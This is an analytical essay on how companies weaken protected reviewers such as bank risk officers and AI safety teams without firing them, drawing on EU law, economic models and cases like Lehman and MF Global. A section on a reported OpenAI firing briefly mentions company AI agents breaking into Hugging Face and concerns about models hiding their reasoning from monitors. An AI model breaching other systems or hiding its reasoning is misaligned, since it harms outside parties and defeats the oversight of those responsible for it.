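# How Protected Reviewers Are Sidelined Without Being Fired: Reassignment, Reorganization and Defunding

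## What dismissal protection covers and what it leaves open

Many companies employ reviewers, people or teams who check, advise on or approve risky decisions that others in the company want to take. A bank has a chief risk officer (CRO), the senior manager who heads its risk function, the staff who measure and limit the bank's risks independently of those who take them. A company that handles a lot of personal data may have a data protection officer, and some AI developers have safety teams that test a model before release.

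Reviewers matter most when their findings are unwelcome, and those findings often go to the executives who control the reviewers' staff, budgets and careers. If those executives can also fire them, reviewers who want to keep their jobs have an incentive to object less. Dismissal protection is meant to weaken that incentive by letting a company remove a reviewer only for stated reasons, or only with the consent of someone other than the executives under review.

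A rule against dismissal covers only the reviewer's removal. It does not settle what information the reviewer can see, how many people work for them, or which decisions are sent to them. Sidelining means reducing a reviewer's influence while keeping them employed, whatever the motive. The definition includes unintended cases because companies often merge teams and cut budgets for ordinary reasons, and these changes can weaken a reviewer.

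### What a bank's risk head may and may not do

EU banking law gives chief risk officers (CROs) one of the most explicit protections against dismissal, but the job it protects is narrower than the title suggests. The European Central Bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common guidance for banks and their supervisors, about banks where the CRO chaired the credit committee, which approves loans. In its April 2022 answer, *Chief Risk Officer (CRO) Chairman Credit Risk Committee*, the EBA concluded that this arrangement broke the rules. A chair is responsible for the loans the committee grants and so cannot check them independently.

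The risk head may still sit on the committee and challenge or object, but has no right to approve anything. A bank may, but need not, also give the risk head a veto over decisions taken below board level, if it specifies the veto's scope and how to appeal it. A risk head without a veto has to persuade others, which requires early notice of a deal, staff to analyse it and a hearing from the board.

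### Article 76, clause by clause

The protection is in Article 76 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Directive. Their *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) rewrote the relevant paragraphs.

Both versions distinguish between two functions of the "management body", which is the whole board. Its "management function" is to direct the bank, and its "supervisory function" is to oversee the people who do. Some countries have a separate board for each function, while others have a single board with executive and non-executive directors. "The supervisory side" refers to the overseers.

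| Clause | 2013 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The risk function is independent of the operational functions; its head is an independent senior manager. | The same holds for risk, compliance and internal audit, which must also be independent of the board's management side and of senior management. |
| Standing | The risk function has "sufficient authority, stature, resources" and access to the board. | The same words cover all three functions. |
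| Part in decisions | The risk function takes an active part in the risk strategy and in all material risk management decisions. | It also has control over how the bank carries out the risk strategy. |
| Direct access | The risk function and its head can go directly to the supervisory side "where necessary". | All three functions have direct access and can report directly; the words "where necessary" are gone. |
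| Removal | The bank may not remove the head of risk without prior approval from the supervisory side. | The same rule protects the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit. |

Article 76 requires the supervisory side to approve the risk head's removal in advance, so executives cannot dismiss the risk head and inform the board afterwards. But it does not list acceptable reasons for removal, so the supervisory side may consent because the risk head is incompetent or merely tiresome. The protection therefore depends on the overseers' willingness to refuse.

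The clause also protects only the "heads of internal control functions", whom the European Parliament and Council defined as the people at the highest hierarchical level who are responsible for effectively managing the function's day-to-day operation. Deputies, unit leaders and analysts are not covered. The amendment did not define "removed", which leaves the courts to decide whether transferring someone, or leaving them in a post stripped of its duties, can count as removal.

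Two other changes made in 2024 support the clause. First, the chair of a bank's supervisory body may no longer also be its chief executive. Supervisors could previously authorise this combination, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *CRD6* (2024). It would have let the chief executive, the main target of the risk head's objections, chair the body that had to approve the risk head's removal. Second, banks must keep written statements of each senior manager's duties and a map of reporting lines, and give them to supervisors on request. This requirement was added because duties in banks were not always clear, and some overlapped or belonged to nobody, according to a recital in the text from the Council of the European Union. A narrowed job or a new reporting line should now appear in these documents. The bank must keep the map current, but Article 88, which contains this duty,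 does not require anyone's consent for a change to the map.

These protections still allow a risk head to be removed. As Clifford Chance explains, supervisors must have the power to remove heads of control functions at large banks whom they judge unsuitable. The bank must also act when one of these heads no longer meets the standards of knowledge, skill and good repute.

### Where the amended text applies

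A directive takes effect mainly through national law, so the dates of the national laws matter as well as the date of the EU text. According to EU Monitor (2024), the amendment entered into force on 9 July 2024, and Member States had to write it into their own law by 10 January 2026 and apply most of it from the following day. In March 2026 the Commission announced that 22 of the 27 had not reported full transposition. It sent them letters of formal notice, the first step of an infringement procedure, and gave them two months to reply (European Commission, *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*). A tracker by van den Bogart (2026), last updated on 27 March, lists Germany among the 22 but also reports that Germany has published its transposing act.

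The delay matters more for heads of compliance and internal audit, who may still depend on older national rules for protection. Heads of risk are less affected because the 2013 Directive already required the consent rule for them. The EBA is also revising its detailed guidelines on internal governance and opened a consultation on 7 August 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance* (2025) reported.

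### Data protection officers and internal auditors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects data protection officers in another way, by limiting the reasons for which a company may act against them. Article 38 prohibits a company from dismissing or penalising an officer for performing the officer's tasks. The GDPR doesn't require anyone outside management to consent to a dismissal, and it allows the company to dismiss the officer for an unrelated reason.

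Each rule has a weakness that the other avoids. The word "penalise" covers treatment short of dismissal, and Article 76 has no equivalent. But an officer who relies on that word has to show that the treatment was connected to the work, and a company can nearly always offer another explanation. A bank's risk head does not have to prove a motive, only that the bank removed them without the supervisory side's approval. This protection does not apply if the bank sidelines the risk head without removing them.

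Heads of internal audit, who check after the fact whether a bank's controls work, are now covered by the same consent rule as risk heads. Article 76 also forbids banks to combine internal audit with any other business line or control function, regardless of who heads it or whether the board approves. The structure of the risk function has no equally firm protection. A smaller bank may give the risk or compliance job to a senior person with other duties, provided that person has the skills, the time and no conflict of interest.

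### One risk officer, six moves

Elena, who is fictional, heads the risk function of a mid-sized bank in a country that has adopted the amended Article 76. She has told the board's risk committee that the bank lends too much against office buildings. The chief executive disagrees. He doubts that the supervisory side would approve her removal, and he never asks. Over the next eighteen months he makes six changes: reassignment, a new reporting line, dissolution, defunding, withheld information and a second approval path. Each has a business reason, possibly a good one.

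In the first case, *reassignment*, the bank puts Elena in charge of a two-year overhaul of its risk software, and her deputy takes over the weekly lending reviews. She keeps her title, her grade and, on the organization chart, distinct responsibility for risk. Elena could argue that the head is the person who effectively manages the function from day to day. If so, her deputy may now be the head, and the bank may have removed Elena without realizing it. The bank would reply that she still holds the highest post in the function, and the definition supports that reading too.

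Next the bank gives her a *new reporting line*, so that the chief financial officer, rather than the chief executive, sets her objectives and appraises her. She can still call the chair of the risk committee whenever she likes, so the bank has respected the direct-access clause. The change is harder to reconcile with the independence clause, which since 2024 has required the risk function to be independent of senior management as well as of the business. But Article 76 does not specify who should appraise a risk head.

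*Dissolution* happens one level below Elena. The bank closes the six-person unit that analysed property loans and moves its members into the lending departments to bring risk expertise closer to the customer. The bank still has a risk function and Elena still heads it. The removal clause doesn't protect the six analysts, because none of them headed the function. *Defunding* then shrinks the remaining function from 40 people to 31 through a hiring freeze. Article 76 requires sufficient resources but doesn't specify an amount.

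With fewer analysts, Elena depends more on what the lending departments send her, and they start sending loan files only after agreeing terms with the borrower. This is *withheld information*, or at least late information. The supervisory side may decide what risk information it receives, in what form and how often, but Article 76 gives Elena no equivalent express right over what the lending departments send her. Her quarterly report to the risk committee still arrives on time and in the agreed format, but it contains less information.

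Finally, the chief executive sets up a committee for important clients that can approve property loans of up to €50 million without her. This is a *second approval path*, a way for a decision to go ahead without the designated reviewer. Of the chief executive's moves, it is the hardest to reconcile with Article 76, which requires the risk function to take an active part in all material risk management decisions. The bank argues that no single loan within the limit is material, but forty of them could total as much as €2 billion.

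Elena still has her post, her salary and her direct access, but she has very little effect on lending. The supervisory side has not had to refuse her removal, because nobody has proposed it. Her best protection is still to use her access to tell the risk committee about all six changes. To do that, she would have to be willing to complain about her own standing to people who have just heard a sensible business reason for each change.

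A supervisor could also object. Member States must allow fines of up to 10% of annual turnover for a bank that lacks the governance arrangements its supervisor has required. But the supervisor would have to argue over whether 31 people are sufficient and whether a €50 million loan is material, whereas a dismissal without approval would have been a clear breach with a definite date.

### Cases without the protection

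Real cases that match Elena's are hard to find. The best-known bank cases, including HBOS in Britain and Lehman Brothers in the United States, predate the Directive of June 2013. Most safety teams at AI companies have never had any dismissal protection. Their employers could have dismissed them but reorganized them instead, and the companies and their critics often give different reasons for this.

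Cases like these are good evidence of how a reviewer can lose influence while still employed, but weak evidence that dismissal protection causes the loss, because the EU rule was not in place to push executives towards other means. Sidelining may simply be easier than firing, with or without a rule. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare similar reviewers with and without protection. The slow transposition of the 2024 amendment might allow such a comparison, since heads of compliance and internal audit are gaining the consent rule at different times in different countries. The comparison would be rough because some of those countries may have protected them already.

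## Why limits on firing can lead executives to other means

A bank's chief executive who is tired of his chief risk officer's warnings about lending too much against offices mainly wants the loans to go through. He could fire her, but moving her, shrinking her team or keeping loan files from her may work just as well. Each method takes money or time, and some need approval from a board that may refuse. If he is determined, he will choose the easiest method that works. The substitution argument is that a rule making firing harder doesn't change his aim, so he turns to the easiest method left.

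Invented numbers can illustrate when a limit on firing leads an executive to reassign a reviewer instead. Suppose silencing the reviewer benefits the executive by 5 units, while firing her harms him by 2 and reassigning her harms him by 3. With no rule, he fires her. If a rule raises the harm from firing to 10, he reassigns her instead, and she is still silenced. If her silence benefits him by only 2.5, he would fire her without the rule, but with it he leaves her in place, so the rule protects her. If reassigning her harmed him by only 1, he would reassign her with or without the rule.

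So the argument applies to an executive who would have fired the reviewer if the dismissal rule hadn't existed, and who cares enough to use a more difficult method instead. It doesn't apply to unintended sidelining, which the rule didn't cause.

### Formal and real authority

The other methods are useful to an executive only if a reviewer can lose control of a decision while keeping her post and rights. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how that happens. It calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*.

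The model has a boss, called the principal, and a subordinate, called the agent, who can carry out one project or none. Several candidate projects look identical at the start, and some are bad enough that neither party would choose one without more information. The principal would earn a profit of *B* from her favourite project, and the agent would get a private benefit of *b* from his, such as an easier job or a better career. Their interests partly overlap, so on average the principal earns α*B* from the agent's favourite and the agent gets β*b* from hers. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean closer alignment.

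The two investigate separately. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder, though each further increase takes more effort than the last, and whoever fails learns nothing. The agent then makes a proposal, and the principal, who has formal authority, decides.

- If the principal knows the payoffs (probability *E*), she picks her favourite and earns *B*, whatever the agent proposed.
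- If only the agent knows them (probability (1 − *E*)*e*), he proposes his own favourite. She accepts, because α*B* is better than nothing and she might do worse by choosing for herself.
- If neither knows them, nothing goes ahead.

Her expected payoff is therefore *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, minus the cost of her investigation. The central result is that a principal who lacks information approves what an informed agent proposes, so real authority passes to him. If *e* is 0.9 and *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance that the agent effectively decides rises from 18% to 72%, even though the principal keeps her right to decide.

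A reviewer with a veto resembles the principal, and the lending department that brings her deals resembles the agent. Overload and urgency both lower *E*. An overloaded principal finds it harder to investigate further and so does less of it. A hiring freeze could have this effect on a risk team. As an example of urgency, Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report and then usually have to approve it. A reviewer who first sees a loan after the department has agreed on its terms has a similar problem.

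The model also gives a legitimate reason for lighter review. When the principal interferes less, the agent has more to gain from investigating and works harder at it, which may leave the principal better off. An executive who complains that heavy review discourages good proposals could therefore be right.

The agent may also hold information that would make the principal's investigation easier, and sharing it raises *E*. He gets β*b* when she knows the payoffs and expects *eb* from proposing his own favourite when she doesn't, so sharing benefits him only if β exceeds *e*. If β is 0.3 and *e* is 0.9, he keeps quiet. A department whose interests differ sharply from the reviewer's therefore has little reason to inform her, although its deals are the ones she most needs to check.

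Rubber-stamping isn't inevitable, though, because it depends on the assumption that the agent's favourite project is no worse for the principal than no project at all. Aghion and Tirole drop that assumption in a footnote. If one of the possible proposals would lose the principal money, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence she can verify that his proposal isn't that one. Bad loans lose money, so a reviewer with a veto can refuse to sign until the file arrives, but a reviewer who only advises can't hold up a loan this way.

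The model explains why withholding information from a reviewer would work. It contains no dismissals, and nobody in it sets out to weaken the principal, so it can't show how often limits on firing lead executives to withhold information.

### An illustration with five conditions

Information is only one of the things a reviewer needs. In a simple model, she stops a bad decision only if five conditions hold: she is still in her post, the company consults her, she has the relevant information, she has the staff and time to analyse it, and her objection binds the people who want to go ahead. The chance that all five hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. All the figures below are invented.

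| Case | In post | Consulted | Informed | Resourced | Able to bind | Chance of stopping the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, fairly safe post | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Protection, nothing else changes | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Protection, information falls | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| No protection, very unsafe post | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

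Full job security adds only about seven percentage points here because the post was already fairly safe. A drop in information from 0.9 to 0.81 would cancel that gain, and a drop to 0.3 would leave the reviewer much weaker than she was without protection. The rule helps more in the last row, where executives would otherwise fire most reviewers who object. Even a badly informed reviewer with a secure post does slightly better there than a well-informed one who will probably lose hers.

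The example assumes that protection does not improve the other four conditions, but it might, since a reviewer with a secure post may demand files more forcefully or object more often.

### Pressure on employees who are costly to dismiss

Wasmer (2006), in *The Economics of Prozac*, modelled a firm that wants to get rid of an ordinary employee who has turned out to be unproductive. The firm can pay the legal cost of a layoff. It can accuse the worker of misconduct, which costs nothing in the model but may fail before a judge. Or it can make the job unpleasant and wait for the worker to resign. The more a layoff costs, the more the firm gains from making the job unpleasant, an effect Wasmer called "placardisation", after the French word for a cupboard. A pay cut might also make the worker resign, but a judge can easily detect it, while psychological pressure is hard to prove. For workers the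 firm wants to keep, the prediction reverses, and the firm improves their conditions so that they stay.

Wasmer tested the idea on a Canadian health survey that followed about 17,000 people from 1994–95 to 2002–03. He measured protection by the period of notice each province requires before a dismissal. He compared stress at work among employees aged 25 to 64 on a 48-point index, controlling for factors including age, education, industry, occupation and past trauma. Going from the least protective province to the most protective was associated with about 0.6 points more stress, or 14% of a standard deviation. Employees with more protection reported more hectic jobs, more conflicting demands and more hostility from the people they worked with. Stress about money and private life had a weaker link to the notice rules, and that link disappeared once Wasmer controlled for stress at work. This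 makes it less likely that people in the more protective provinces are just more stressed in general.

The result is fragile. Canada has only ten provinces, and too few people moved between them for Wasmer to compare the same person under different rules with precision. When he estimated each employee's own notice period and controlled for region, industry and occupation together, the link disappeared. The stress index also gives little weight to fear of losing one's job, which counts for at most 4 of its 48 points. Wasmer acknowledged that a heavier weight could have turned the overall effect negative.

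Only part of this carries over to reviewers. Needing a board's consent to fire someone is a much bigger obstacle than having to give a few weeks' notice. Stress is also a poor measure of lost influence, since a risk officer with nothing to review may feel little of it. Nor does an executive who wants her silent need her to resign. A poll that Wasmer cites measures something closer to sidelining. In 2000, Ipsos asked 471 French employees about bullying, and 16% said that a supervisor had taken away their responsibilities or given their work to colleagues. France protects jobs strongly, but the poll has no comparison with a country where protection is weaker.

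I think Wasmer's point about proof is the part that applies most easily to other settings, such as boards. Directors can hardly miss the dismissal of a risk officer, but they may never hear that the officer wasn't invited to a meeting.

### Japanese firms and the window desk

Japan is a closer parallel, because some of its large firms have kept unwanted staff on the payroll with little or nothing to do. Before the economic bubble burst, the worst an incompetent worker had to fear was a "window desk", a safe and salaried post without responsibilities, according to The Independent's *Japan's workers aren't sacked, they're driven to suicide*. Firms then had to shrink, and Kiyotsugu Shitara, secretary-general of the Tokyo Managers' Union, told the newspaper that companies disliked paying for redundancies, so they made people's lives unbearable until they quit.

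Later reports describe a more organized form of the same practice. Workplace Insight's *Are Japanese firms using banishment rooms to get rid of unwanted employees?* reported that Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare investigated Panasonic, NEC, Sony and Sharp, among others, over units that allegedly existed to demoralise unwanted employees into leaving. The investigation does not prove the allegation, and a transfer in Japan can also be an attempt to save someone's job. The ministry's general description of long-term employment lists transfers and secondments to related firms among the steps employers take in a recession before considering dismissals.

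There is little data. The ministry handled more than 6,000 complaints about bullying in fiscal 2002, 25% more than a year earlier, and successfully mediated only about 200 cases, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). But its complaints system was only two years old, so part of the rise may reflect employees learning about it. Complaint counts also miss many cases. In a government survey cited in *Prevalence, characteristics, and psychological outcomes of workplace cyberbullying during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a third of victims took no action because they thought it would solve nothing or harm them at work.

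It is also unclear whether dismissal law is the cause. *Dismissals in Japan* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rated Japan's protection of permanent workers among the strictest in 2004 but placed Japan in the less strict third of its members in 2013. *The dark side of Japanese management in the 1990s* (Meek, 2004) instead attributes workplace bullying to childhood socialization and Japanese history. Complaint counts and interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

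The window desk shows that a company can take away nearly all of a person's work without changing the employment contract. But employers gave window desks to people they had no use for or thought poor at their jobs, whereas an executive may sideline a reviewer because she is good at hers. A chief risk officer also has the right to go to the board, which few people at a window desk could do.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

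OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang outright around the start of October 2026. Company security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. News reports mention no special protection against dismissal, and the speed of events suggests that the three had none.

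OpenAI said it fired the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied that the decisions concerned "raising safety concerns or speaking out" and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. The statement gave no details of the violations. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

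The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him for how he communicated with the nonprofit. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni had argued internally against model designs that hide this reasoning. The researchers said in their letter to the board, reported by Financial Express, that he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

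Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT team to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which explanation is right. If OpenAI's is correct, a consent rule might not have saved the researchers' jobs, because someone outside management could have reviewed the evidence and agreed to their removal. But that person would have heard both sides first. Instead, the three researchers made their case to the board in an open letter after they had lost their posts.

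The case appears to fit the substitution argument, because no rule prevented the company from firing people and it fired them. But this is only one case, and other AI companies have reorganized safety teams that they were free to dismiss. The OpenAI case also shows that firing can harm a company even when no rule limits it. OpenAI had to defend itself publicly within hours, and its former employees told reporters that their colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. An executive who wants to avoid such attention has a reason to prefer a quiet transfer, whether or not the law restricts firing.

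### Slower and easier to notice

Protection may still help if it forces executives to use slower and more conspicuous methods. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead and can reverse him afterwards, but loses something by doing so. She reverses him only when she would gain more than she loses. Similarly, an executive who has to redraw reporting lines and set up a new committee to get past a protected reviewer may decide that a minor dispute isn't worth the trouble.

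Delay also helps the reviewer. OpenAI acted about a week after it examined the researchers' phones, while the chief executive in Elena's story needed eighteen months and six changes. Throughout that time, Elena could still go to the risk committee. Some of his changes would also leave a record in the bank's map of reporting lines.

The practical value of this is uncertain because the argument so far rests on theory. It also depends on which method the executive picks. A board can see a hiring freeze in the headcount and a new boss on the organization chart. But a loan file that arrives two days late leaves hardly any trace, so the board will probably have to ask the reviewer to find out about it.

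## Reassigning the reviewer or narrowing the job

A board that sees a reassignment may not recognize it as a loss of power. A company that moves its head of risk usually announces her new title and names a successor, so the review function looks intact. But the reviewer's powers belong to her old post. When she leaves it, she loses her seat in meetings about risk, her say over limits and the staff who did her analysis, even if she keeps her salary and gains a grander title.

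A company can also keep the post but narrow the job. It may take one kind of risk out of the reviewer's duties, exclude the reviewer from meetings where executives make large decisions, or leave the reviewer with a fraction of the former staff. Outsiders are even less likely to notice this, because the title stays the same and the company has nothing to announce. They would have to compare the old job description with the new one. Some companies replace the reviewer and also give the successor a narrower job.

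### Lehman Brothers and the policy-relations post

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Madelyn Antoncic had run its risk management for five years, until a reshuffle in late 2007. The most detailed account of her disagreements with management is in the bankruptcy examiner's report, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), which drew on about 34 million pages of documents and interviews with more than 250 people. Most of the documents date from the time of the events, but the interviews took place after the bankruptcy, without an oath or a transcript.

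In 2006 Lehman changed how it invested its own money. It had mostly acquired loans and property debt to package and sell, which some of its officers called the "moving" business. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, now wanted more "storage", which meant holding commercial property, private equity stakes and leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies) for longer. These assets could earn more but were hard to sell in a downturn. Fuld believed other banks were already profiting from such investments and that Lehman was missing out.

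The main control on this strategy was the risk appetite limit, a ceiling meant to reflect how much Lehman could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Every day the firm added up its exposure to market moves, defaults and other events, and compared the total with the limit. The limit was $2.3 billion for 2006. For 2007 Antoncic argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion, but Lehman chose $3.3 billion, apparently as a compromise with other senior managers.

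Antoncic's figures would have raised the risk appetite limit by 13% to 17%, close to the 15% annual increase planned in a Lehman strategy presentation in March 2006. The firm instead raised it by 43%. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and the old method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower. For this dispute, Valukas cites emails from November 2006 as well as an interview with Antoncic. Her correspondents included Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, who later took her job.

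Antoncic lost more completely over the size of individual loans. Lehman had agreed with the rating agencies to limit the size of any one leveraged loan and how much the firm could lose on it. The limit was lower than its competitors' and kept Lehman out of some big deals, so in late 2006 management decided to stop enforcing it. Antoncic wanted to keep it, partly because the terms of these loans increasingly favoured the private equity firms over the banks. Alex Kirk, who was primarily responsible for the leveraged loan business, agreed with her. Fuld, the firm's president Joseph Gregory and the investment banking head Hugh McGee overruled them both. This part of the account comes from interviews with Antoncic and Kirk. Kirk's support makes it more credible, because the looser rule let his own business grow.

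Lehman exceeded its $3.3 billion risk limit within the first few months of its 2007 financial year. In May it committed to buying Archstone, a large property company, but until August it left its biggest risk in that deal, a $2.3 billion equity stake, out of the daily risk calculation. Including the stake would have shown at once that Lehman was over its limit. After the firm included it, Lehman stayed over the limit for several months and then raised the limit again. Between December 2006 and December 2007, it raised the limit three times, to $4 billion. It eventually exceeded its separate limits on commercial property by 70% and on leveraged loans by 100%.

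Lehman's monthly stress tests, which estimated losses in a severe crisis, gave little warning because they excluded commercial property and private equity. Until late 2007, they also left out, apparently by accident, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made. An experimental test in 2008 estimated a possible loss of $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion from property and private equity. By then Lehman had owned the assets for a long time, and nobody showed the results to senior management.

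In July 2007 a Lehman risk manager told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the firm, that risk appetite was a true, hard limit. According to the SEC's notes, Antoncic then came in and gave "virtually the same speech". An official at that meeting would have had little reason to suspect that she had been losing arguments about limits since the previous autumn.

Lehman Brothers (2007) announced three appointments on 20 September 2007, effective 1 December. Erin Callan, from the investment banking division, would replace O'Meara as chief financial officer, and O'Meara would become global head of risk management. Antoncic would take a new role as global head of financial market policy relations and build contacts with government financial officials. Fuld said the firm's success depended on using "our best people's strengths and experiences", and that all three would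 now be able to contribute even more.

Lehman praised Antoncic in the announcement and mentioned no disagreement. It noted that *Risk* magazine had named her bank risk manager of the year and that she had once been a Federal Reserve economist, which suited a job dealing with officials. The change did not seem to weaken risk management either. O'Meara became responsible for all aspects of the firm's risk and reported to Fuld and Gregory. A managing director at the rating agency Fitch told reporters that O'Meara and Antoncic were both very strong managers.

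Antoncic lost a division of roughly 450 professionals and the risk head's place on the committee that decided what to do when Lehman exceeded its overall limit. She now reported to the chief legal officer.

The claim that Lehman moved Antoncic because of her objections comes from press reports in 2008. Valukas mentions them as a reason to investigate, not as a finding. Journalists writing after the bankruptcy also reported that colleagues had asked her to leave executive committee meetings when risk came up. If so, she was excluded from those discussions before she was transferred, but this account appears to be later recollection. Two emails are better evidence that the risk function was weak. On 1 September 2008 a Lehman manager wrote to O'Meara that the risk function had "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm", and nine days later another complained of a history of "end arounds"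 on risk decisions. Neither email explains Antoncic's transfer nine months earlier.

Lehman pursued property and leveraged loans aggressively until July 2007, and Antoncic was in her post throughout, so it is hard to see her transfer as a way to get deals through. Her superiors could overrule her without moving her. A stronger risk head might have mattered more afterwards, when the firm had to decide how fast to sell assets. Instead, its net assets grew by another 11% between August 2007 and February 2008.

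The transfer may also have a more ordinary explanation. If Lehman wanted Callan as chief financial officer, it needed another senior job for O'Meara, and Antoncic's was an obvious choice.

Valukas found that management had regularly disregarded or overruled the firm's risk controls, but found no legal claim worth bringing against the officers. Delaware law protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational, and Lehman's limits were internal rules that managers could waive. The directors knew about the $3.3 billion ceiling and told Valukas they had agreed with the strategy, but management had not told them that it no longer enforced the limit on single loans. In written testimony to Congress in April 2010, Valukas (2010) added that Lehman's models had accurately shown that it was exceeding its limits.

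### MF Global and the second risk officer

MF Global, a futures broker, went bankrupt at the end of October 2011. Michael Roseman had been its chief risk officer since August 2008, but in January 2011 the company told him that it no longer needed him. MF Global therefore removed Roseman rather than sidelining him. It may have sidelined the post, since his successor, Michael Stockman, had the same title but, by some accounts, a smaller job.

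Roseman had warned about the company's growing holdings of Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Irish and Greek government bonds. Under Jon Corzine, who became chief executive in the spring of 2010, MF Global bought such bonds with borrowed money and pledged them as collateral until they matured. The trades made money as long as the governments repaid and MF Global could meet its lenders' demands for more collateral in the meantime. Roseman worried that either condition could fail. The table follows his testimony at a hearing on 2 February 2012, published in the House Financial Services Committee's *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2* (2012). Several of the amounts are his recollection.

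| 2010 | Amount | Roseman's part |
|---|---|---|
| March | Less than $500 million held | Limits were already in place for the ordinary brokerage business. |
| June–July | $1 billion limit | He cautioned Corzine about defaults, then agreed to the limit. |
| Mid-September | Limits of $1.5–2 billion | He became more concerned and told Corzine that further increases needed the board's approval. |
| Late October | $3.5–4 billion held | He warned that the company could run short of cash. Others called his scenarios implausible. |
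| November | $4.75 billion limit | He presented management's request to the board along with his own stress scenarios. The board approved it, subject to another look in 2011. |

Roseman did not accuse Corzine of breaking the limits. As far as he could remember, either he and Corzine or the board had approved every increase. He also said that Corzine had let him give his opinion in board meetings. He failed to persuade the board in November and lost his job about two months later.

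Corzine gave a different reason for replacing Roseman. According to a congressman who quoted his earlier testimony, Corzine had wanted someone "more fully attuned to the broker-dealer side of our business" and also cited issues with how people worked together. MF Global was trying to become an investment bank, and Stockman had been chief risk officer for the Americas at the Swiss bank UBS. But Roseman had also worked in that business, co-managing an options portfolio at one firm and overseeing the risks of US trading and underwriting at another. He told the committee that he fully disagreed with Corzine's description.

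Roseman testified that he was "not in a position to answer" why he left, and then that his views on risk had "certainly played a factor". Two news reports went further than his testimony. Fox Business' *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings* quoted only the second remark. The trade-press report *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges* described him as dismissed for raising concerns about liquidity, the company's ability to find cash when it needed it.

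Stockman recalled that a search firm first called him in September or October 2010. Roseman said that his disagreement with Corzine became much more serious in September. The search therefore seems to have begun during the dispute but before the November board meeting, so Roseman's presentation there can't have prompted it. The dates also fit Corzine's explanation, because he was changing the company's business during the same months.

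It is also unclear how far the job changed. Stockman told the House Financial Services Committee that his responsibilities were largely the same as Roseman's. He had about 60 staff and reported to the board on risk. But he answered to the chief operating officer, Bradley Abelow, while Roseman had answered to the chief executive. He also had no formal responsibility for managing liquidity risk, although Roseman described a risk framework that covered every category of risk.

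In practice, Stockman's team could estimate how much cash lenders might demand in a crisis, but he relied on the finance and treasury departments to judge whether MF Global had enough. In October 2011 those departments led work on a "break-the-glass" plan for a credit downgrade. One of Stockman's senior staff contributed scenarios, but Stockman testified that he had not seen the finished plan while at the company.

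In *Judge Chief Risk Officers by Their Paychecks*, an opinion piece in American Banker, Francine McKenna argued that Corzine had used Abelow to block the risk officer's route to the board. She also noted that Stockman's starting salary was $300,000, less than Roseman's final salary of $350,000, which is odd if the company was paying for greater experience. But salary was only part of Roseman's pay, and his $1.35 million severance included $1 million in target bonuses for 2011. In a harsher report that November, the subcommittee's Republican staff concluded that Corzine had created an authoritarian atmosphere in which nobody could challenge his decisions.

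Several members of Congress suggested at the hearing that Corzine had wanted a "yes man". Stockman objected to the term, and his record partly supports him. In March 2011 he sent the board a memo with a scenario in which the company would need about $761 million more. For his first few months he considered the bonds an acceptable risk, but in July he recommended hedging or reducing them, and in August he warned the board. By his account, the directors and senior management then decided to stop adding to the position.

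On 24 October, a week before the bankruptcy, Corzine told investors that the trades carried relatively little underlying risk. Stockman testified that he had no reason to doubt him at that point. Even after the collapse, Stockman thought the company might have survived with the bonds on its books, whereas Roseman believed it would still exist if it had never bought them.

The handover may have mattered as much as the job description. Roseman and his successor, Stockman, spent about an hour together a few weeks after Stockman arrived. Stockman remembered that the bonds came up but not that Roseman expressed any specific concern about them. He also read board minutes from late 2010, which showed that Roseman and the directors had discussed the risks. He found no specific sign of concern in the minutes, and knowing that the risks had been discussed gave him some confidence. He did not learn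 of Roseman's objection, even though Roseman had taken it to the board.

### Richard Bowen at Citigroup

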